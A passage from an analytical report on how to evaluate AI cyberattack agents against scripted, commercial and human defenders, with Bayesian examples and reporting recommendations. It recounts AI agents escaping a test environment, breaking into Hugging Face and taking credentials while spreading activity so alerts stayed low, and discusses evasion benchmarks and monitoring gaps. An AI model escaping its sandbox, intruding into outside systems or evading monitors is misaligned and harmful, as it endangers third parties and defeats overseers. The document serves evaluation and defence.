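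0.2 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.333 ≈ 0.28

and the last term is the success against a filter. Either the totals are wrong or the claim of universal failure is. The filters also don't investigate or remove an intruder, so getting past one would be a smaller achievement than evading a defender.

### A commercial security product

Many companies use endpoint detection and response software, which watches individual machines for signs of an attack and can act without waiting for a person. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) set up a network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. They attacked it with NodeZero, an automated penetration tester made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. The experiment tests AI agents that adjust Defender's settings, while the attacker stays the same.

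In early trials, alerts from previous attacks built up and the product began to treat the machines as high-risk. It then isolated machines, restricted user accounts and stopped NodeZero's actions so early that several runs in a row produced almost no results. Prinos and Brush now clear the old alerts and undo the product's restrictions after every experiment. A person has to release restricted accounts by hand, because the product offers no automatic way to do it.

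An evaluator testing an AI attacker against such a product would face the same problem. The attacker could do well on its first attempt and badly on its fifth only because the product had begun treating activity as more suspicious, and a model tested second would seem weaker than one tested first. Clearing the alerts between attempts makes them comparable, but it also removes an advantage the defence has in practice. A company's security software keeps a record of earlier failed attacks, so a patient attacker would have to deal with the suspicion it had already caused.

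Prinos and Brush also found that the product's automatic behaviour varied during the evaluation. Microsoft doesn't disclose how the product makes its automatic decisions, so researchers can't keep the defender's behaviour fixed as they can in CybORG. A commercial product isn't necessarily a strong opponent. Prinos and Brush cite a test of 11 such products against four simulated attack campaigns, in which most products neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks.

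### What the defenders noticed at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. The incident shows how a real company's defences responded to AI attackers, although nobody had planned it as a test of Hugging Face's security.

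Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI. The agents gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security records, and that a combination of signals revealed the intrusion.

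The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company first tried leading AI models, but their safety restrictions blocked the analysis of malicious code. It then switched to GLM, an open-weight model.

Detection doesn't seem to have been quick. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days, about 160 an hour. If Hugging Face removed the agents soon after noticing them, the agents had been working unnoticed for several days.

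SANS, which sells security training, describes a four-day attack by an AI agent on an unnamed company. The length of the attack and the use of an open-weight model in the response match Hugging Face's account, so this is probably the same incident. SANS quotes the defenders' review: "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level." The agent spread its work over several paths, so no single event was serious enough for the system to call someone in.

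A scripted defender such as Heuristic Restore would not have had this problem because it responds to every alert, which a real security team can't do. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which analysts received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, came from real attacks. An attacker that looks far too noisy in CAGE 2 could therefore go unnoticed in a large company for some time.

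Decoys might have helped, and the defending team said it should have had some. SANS argues that an agent issuing thousands of commands is more likely than a careful person to touch one early. The agents in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* kept triggering honeypots too. Decoys are also the most reliable sensors in CAGE 4, so the simulator seems to match real networks fairly well on this point.

OpenAI took longer to understand what its agents were doing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour appeared in the company's research environment more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI did notice unexpected behaviour and investigate, but according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of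 the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), it learned that it was responsible for the attack only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

### Why incidents don't give a success rate

Calculating a success rate requires the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. One known break-in could be the only success in two attempts or in 2,000. Ordinary security measures may have stopped other attempts without anyone realising an AI agent was behind them, and companies have little reason to publish attempts they stop.

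A company can disclose an intrusion only if somebody has noticed it, so the detection rate among disclosed intrusions is 100 per cent, however many others remain hidden. The Hugging Face case shows that a real company can fail to stop AI agents before they reach internal data and can find them afterwards, but it doesn't show how often either happens.

AI developers are better placed to count intrusion attempts, because their logs can record what their agents did even when the target noticed nothing. A list of every outside system the agents tried to enter, with the result and any response, would give a success rate for those agents against those targets. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents accessed other organisations' systems as well as Hugging Face's. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research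 groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident only from 7 to 13 July, but a full count would have to cover a longer period.

### Results by type of defence

The table includes two results from the Swedish trial, whose attacker was the automated tool Lore. The attackers and networks differ between studies, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences.

| Defence | Source | Attacker | Result |
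|---|---|---|---|
| None | AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos Preview | Finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts |
| None | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 of 30 flags; 6 and 11 of 13 company machines |
| Script that responds to every alert | Nyberg and colleagues | Lore, guided setting | Damage fell from 2,883 to 1,479 |
| Web filters with fixed rules | Liu and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Ten language models | No successes according to the text; three models with one success each according to the table |
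| Antivirus software, honeypots and a simulated defender, on some networks only | Liu and colleagues, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* | Six AI systems | Best system completed 31.7% of tasks across all networks |
| Commercial product with automatic response | Prinos and Brush | NodeZero | Almost no results in several runs after alerts had built up |
| AI defender | Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 to 21 of 30 flags; 6 and 11 of 13 company machines |
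| Five people with experience in log analysis | Nyberg and colleagues | Lore, guided setting | Damage fell from 2,883 to 2,141 |
| Company security team with AI tools | Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents | Agents reached internal data and credentials before the company stopped them; number of attempts unknown |

None of these sources reports a controlled test of a strong language-model attacker against a professional security team, with a known number of attempts and a record of when the team noticed each one. In the Swedish trial, human defenders faced a simpler attacker. The attackers in the Hugging Face incident were capable, but there is no count of their attempts. Running a current model against the people and equipment from the Swedish trial would fill much of this gap.

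## What a win or a loss lets an evaluator conclude

Suppose an AI attacker beats a scripted defender in a cyber gym, and its evaluator wants to know whether it could also evade competent defence on a real network. The win supports that conclusion only if four things are true:

1. The attacker's actions in the gym correspond to actions it could take on a real network.
2. Whether the defender notices the attacker depends on how the attacker behaves.
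3. The defender is strong, and the evaluator has used several that differ from each other.
4. The attacker would also beat defenders it has never met.

Different studies bear on different conditions, and Reynolds (2026) warns in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that good evidence for each step does not guarantee good evidence for the conclusion. One study may end with a different system, network or outcome from the one the next study starts with, and using the same word for both can hide the difference. In Reynolds's example from legal research, vendors advertised their AI tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later test found hallucinations in more than 17 per cent of queries. In cybersecurity, the word "defence" can hide such a difference because it covers both Heuristic Restore and the security team at Hugging Face.

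### Checking the four conditions

The CAGE games give an attacker a short list of actions, which leaves out skills that AI models used in a December 2026 test. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models analysed network protocols, used cryptography and built or repaired their own tools. CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE games, has no actions for any of this, so neither a win nor a loss there shows whether an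 attacker has these skills.

Detection in CAGE 2 depends only loosely on how the attacker behaves. Blue sees every scan, however carefully Red works, but misses some careless behaviour. Claypoole and colleagues note, for example, that repeated exploits on a machine Red already controls do not seem to alert Blue. They add that the game assumes every attack is known and that effective ways of detecting it exist. CAGE 2 therefore cannot represent an attacker who stays hidden by using a technique that no detection rule covers, as a real attacker might.

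More realistic tests can fail the same condition. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results were no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the reasons for replacing public hacking puzzles with custom ranges. But AISI reported in July 2026 that its ranges still had no active defenders.

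The best CAGE 2 defenders do well against B-line and Meander, the attackers they trained on, but their exploitability is mostly unknown. They are also less varied as opponents than their number suggests. Reynolds notes that evidence that seems independent can be dependent if it shares data or an origin. Ten defenders trained against the same two scripts may share a weakness, and an attacker that finds it would beat all ten.

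Reynolds applies a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to unfamiliar defenders. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits equally well with the theory that emeralds are green and the theory that they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The theories disagree only about emeralds that nobody has examined yet.

A hundred wins against the scripted defender Heuristic Restore could mean that a system evades defenders in general, or only that it keeps exploiting machines until one exploit happens to raise no alert. In either case the system should keep beating the same script, so another hundred games can't show which is true. Games against a different defender could, for example one that also inspects machines without waiting for an alert. Several CAGE 2 defenders did much worse once researchers altered the attacker, and an attacker's success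 could be just as specific to its opponent.

### How far a result should move an estimate

Even when the conditions hold only partly, a result can be some evidence. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, treats a benchmark result as the start of an inference whose assumptions should be stated. The following example makes such an inference using invented numbers.

Before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system can evade real defences. A system that can would beat the scripted defender 95 per cent of the time, but one that can't would still win 80 per cent of the time, because there are many ways to beat a weak defender without evasion.

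Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 can evade real defence, and 190 of them win. The other 800 can't, and 640 of them win. The probability that a winner can evade real defence is therefore

190 / (190 + 640) ≈ 23%

Of the 170 systems that lose, 10 can evade real defence:

10 / (10 + 160) ≈ 6%

A win raises the estimate by three percentage points, and a loss lowers it by 14. The starting estimate makes little difference to this imbalance. If the evaluator starts at 50 per cent, for example, a win raises the estimate to 54 per cent and a loss lowers it to 20 per cent.

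Playing more games helps less than it would if each game were independent evidence. In that case, ten wins in a row would raise the estimated chance that a system can evade real defence from 20 to 58 per cent. But the 80 per cent win rate for systems that can't evade real defence is an average over very different systems. Some of them have found a trick that works on this script and win nearly every game, so ten wins mostly rule out the systems that win by luck.

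A win against a harder opponent is stronger evidence that a system can evade real defences. Suppose a strong, unfamiliar defender loses to 60 per cent of the systems that can do so and to only 5 per cent of the others. One win against it then raises the estimated probability that a system has this ability from 20 to 75 per cent.

The evaluator also has to decide beforehand what counts as a win, because the CAGE games produce only scores. With a low bar, such as "does more damage than B-line", more systems with no skill at evasion win. If they won as often as the skilled ones, a win would be no evidence of that skill.

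### When a system loses because of its setup

The loss in the example was informative because able systems seldom lost. This is no longer true if the test setup often causes losses. Suppose that in 30 per cent of tests an interface fault makes the system lose regardless of its ability, and that the other tests go as before. Able systems now lose 33.5 per cent of the time and the others 44 per cent. The table compares the three invented tests, all starting from 20 per cent.

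| Test | Able systems that win | Other systems that win | Estimate after a win | Estimate after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted defender | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Scripted defender, faulty interface in 30% of tests | 66.5% | 56% | 23% | 16% |
| Strong, unfamiliar defender | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |

The fault stops both kinds of system equally often, so a win still raises the estimate by as much as before. But a loss now lowers it by only four points instead of 14. A loss could even raise the estimate if the interface handicaps able systems more than others. For instance, a language model that can write exploits might struggle with a string of 52 bits that a small neural network trained in the gym handles easily.

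Such faults are realistic. In CAGE 4, an AI attacker that gives an order every turn could lose most of its moves because of how the simulator handles long actions.

The software around a model also affects results outside gyms. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, gave a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) a program with nine planted weaknesses. With a full set of handcrafted components, the model found all nine. Without them, it never produced a crash that confirmed a weakness, although it cited the right line of code in two of the nine cases. An evaluator who had tested only the bare model would have reported almost no ability. Wins can mislead too, because the handcrafted components may account for much of the success. In a gym, a wrapper that lists the sensible moves each turn could make a weak attacker look capable.

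Developers and testers acknowledge that scores may understate a model's ability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls its model's offensive ability "competent but clearly bounded", but says that the software used to run the model was not tuned for security work and that better software would probably raise the scores. The bound therefore applies to Beam with that software. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI cautions that its tests may slightly underestimate open models because nobody tuned the models for the evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards even the perfect results on Zero Energy as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

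Losses matter because developers can use them to argue that a model is safe. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual form of this "inability argument". A red team identifies ways the AI could cause serious harm and designs proxy tasks that any system able to cause harm in those ways should also be able to do. The developer then shows that the AI fails the tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has, and that the AI will stay incapable while in use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK institute, applies this approach to cyberattacks by linking risk models to proxy tasks and then to test results.

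A loss in a CAGE game is weak evidence that a system can't cause harm. A system that relies on stolen passwords or new exploits could fail in CybORG and still be dangerous on a real network, so it may not need to beat the scripted opponent to do harm. For the loss to count, there must also be evidence that the evaluator tried hard to make the system succeed.

Some simple checks would catch the worst mistakes. The evaluator can give the system B-line's 15 steps and have it carry them out on an undefended network. If it can't, a loss to a defender shows only that the setup doesn't work or that the system can't follow a list. The evaluator can also compare the orders the system gave with the actions the simulator carried out.

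An attacker that loses to a strong defender in a sound test can still do a lot of harm, because many organisations don't have a strong defender. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

### Why scripted opponents are still worth using

The realistic alternative is slow and expensive. Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. CAGE 2 uses 1,000 games per pairing. Running Zero Energy that many times in sequence would take about 21 months and cost around $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's medians. AISI made 12 runs, all successful, so the 95 per cent interval still includes a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent.

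A gym's network takes almost no time to run, although a language model attacker adds time because it has to choose an action every turn. The evaluator can also restore the network to exactly the same state, which allows controlled experiments that commercial security products don't. For example, an evaluator can replay a game with the same random draws and change only the chance that a quiet scan raises an alert. If the attacker then scans as often as before, its scanning probably doesn't depend on the risk of detection.

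Repeatability also helps developers compare versions of a system. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, points out that a benchmark can help detect the effect of a meaningful change even if it measures a broad capability poorly. If a new version of an attacker repeats fewer scans and avoids more decoys than the old one under identical conditions, the way it plans has changed. The developer can learn this without knowing how either version would do against a real security team.

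Safety is another advantage of CybORG. An agent whose only output is a choice from the menu can't attack anything real, unless it also has a command line on the computer that runs the simulator. By contrast, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping a test environment. AISI has also published an incident report on unexpected agent behaviour in its tests of seven models, which covered 122 runs on two ranges.

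Public code lets other people find mistakes in a test, which outsiders cannot do when the test is private. Emerson and colleagues found mistakes in CAGE 2 this way, and Rice and colleagues found some in CAGE 4. Claypoole and colleagues give an earlier example, the public evaluations of intrusion detection systems that the American defence research agency DARPA ran in 1998 and 1999. These gave researchers a common reference, and John McHugh later published a detailed critique of their design.

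Scripts also provide a minimum bar. If a system has a working interface and evaluators have made a serious attempt at prompting it, but it still can't outperform B-line against Heuristic Restore, it has shown little ability to plan an attack within the game. When realistic ranges are scarce, evaluators can reasonably test other systems first, but the result doesn't show that the weak system is safe.

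### Why critics would leave them out

The main objection to scripted defenders is that a win against one changes an evaluator's conclusions very little. In the invented example, the evaluator learns almost nothing from the most likely outcome. Scripted games are easy to run in large numbers, but that doesn't help much if a thousand of them only measure the wrong thing more precisely.

There is also evidence that models can improve at attacking without improving at evasion. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success on network attack tasks rose from 94 to 100 per cent. On real software and hardware, the newer model solved 86 of 226 challenges and the older one 34. But on evasion tasks, the scores were 52 and 51 per cent. These evasion tasks are short and well defined, so they don't test a model against a live security team,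 but they measure evasion separately, which CAGE's reward doesn't.

The public code helps auditors, but it also lets developers train an attacker against KEEP for as long as they like. A language model may also have read the defenders' rules during training. The evaluator then can't tell whether a win reflects general skill or preparation for a known opponent.

Critics can also argue that people will misread the results. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews complaints that many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, and that the problem is worst for those that promise to measure general abilities. "The model failed to defeat an automated network defender" is accurate for a loss in CAGE 2, but a reader would probably picture something like the security software on a company laptop. A realistic test has its own faults, such as the lack of a security team, but readers can understand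 that more easily than the limits of CybORG's alert table.

I think critics of scripted defenders are right about claims of evasion, and supporters are right about nearly everything else. A scripted defender is useful for debugging an evaluation and comparing attackers, but it is a bad basis for saying what an attacker could do to a competent security team.

### Evidence that could change either side's mind

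Researchers could test part of the disagreement by running a dozen AI attackers of different strengths against the gym's defenders, and then on a monitored network where somebody responds to alerts. Both sides should agree on the comparison before seeing the scores.

Critics would have to accept gym scores as useful evidence if the scores predicted which systems stayed unnoticed on the monitored network, including for systems and defenders the researchers hadn't used to work out the relationship. If several systems lost to the scripted defenders, and not because of a faulty interface, but then got past real monitoring, supporters would have to stop treating a win over the scripts as even a minimum bar. If the scores predicted only which systems reached their target, both sides would be partly right, and evaluators would need another test for evasion.

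The monitored network can be a copy of a company's live system, so that evaluators get real alerts without putting the working network at risk. In one experiment, AISI used AI models to look for weaknesses in a staging environment, a copy of its own systems with the same detection and defences.

Such a study might also make the gym unnecessary for some decisions. Reynolds distinguishes evidence that extends a benchmark result from evidence that replaces it. If a system has already faced the security team an evaluator cares about, its score against Heuristic Restore adds little.

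### What a sound report contains

A report on an AI attacker should first state the claim it is meant to support. *EvalSafetyGap* asks for the intended interpretation, the population it covers, the test procedure and the decision that depends on the result. For a gym, the report should say whether the claim is about beating these defenders, planning attacks in general or evading real security teams. The evidence it then needs includes at least the following:

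| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Results against several defenders of different designs, each listed separately | An average can hide one defender that every attacker beats |
| Results against some defenders that the developer hasn't seen | Preparation for a known opponent can look like skill |
| The strongest attacker found by a best-response search against each defender, and the effort spent on the search | This shows how weak the defender is and gives the AI attacker's score a scale |
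| How often each defender raises an alarm or intervenes when nobody is attacking | A defender that reacts to everything will also "detect" every attack |
| Scores for people attacking the same network with the same tools and time | Without them, nobody knows whether a score is good |
| Reaching the goal and going unnoticed, as separate results | A fast, noisy attacker and a quiet one can have the same win rate |
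| The prompts, the interface, the number of attempts and any practice allowed | These can cause a loss or produce a win |

Evaluators need to measure false-alarm rates as carefully as detection rates. Suppose a defender reports an intruder in 35 of 100 games against an AI attacker. If it also reports an intruder in 30 of 100 games against an attacker that does nothing, it barely detects the AI attacker. If it reports an intruder in only 2 of those 100 games, it probably noticed the AI attacker about a third of the time. CAGE's Sleep attacker does nothing, so it makes the false-alarm rate easy to measure.

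The report also has to define what counts as noticing. A raised alert is a weak criterion, because a defender may not act on it. A better one is that the defender opens an investigation or acts against a machine the attacker controls. The timing also matters, because a defender that notices an intrusion after the attacker has finished can only clean up.

These invented results show why the outcomes should be separate:

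| Attacker | Reached the goal unnoticed | Reached the goal after being noticed | Didn't reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| B | 5 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

Attackers A and B both have a win rate of 60 per cent. B usually wins because the defender responds too slowly, so a faster defender would stop most of B's attacks, but A would still be a threat.

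*StealthBench* (2026) found differences of this kind when it ran eight models on 14 hacking scenarios. GLM 5.2 solved the most tasks, but it behaved recklessly in 36 per cent of cases and came third when solutions also had to be stealthy. Trinity was the stealthiest on the tasks it solved, but it solved only 41 per cent of all tasks and came last. A panel of three language models judged the stealth, and nobody has yet checked whether security software detects the same mistakes. The ratings are therefore useful in a report but can't replace a defender's own records.

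Evaluators should report an uncertainty estimate with every win or loss rate. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review in which only 16 per cent of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In a gym, that estimate should reflect variation across random seeds and separately trained copies of a defender, not only across repeated games with one copy.

Evaluators should also publish a record of each game. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that overall scores give too little evidence to check what a benchmark measures. For CAGE, a useful record would contain the attacker's orders, the actions the simulator carried out, the alerts, and the true state of every machine on each turn. A reader could then see whether an attacker avoided a decoy or never came near one.

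A report should disclose faults in the test even when they make the result less impressive. AISI disclosed that a mistake in Zero Energy's router had given the models access to internal systems from the start. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. It plans to test the next version from starting positions outside and inside the network. Reports on CAGE attackers should make the same distinction, because those attackers always start with a foothold.
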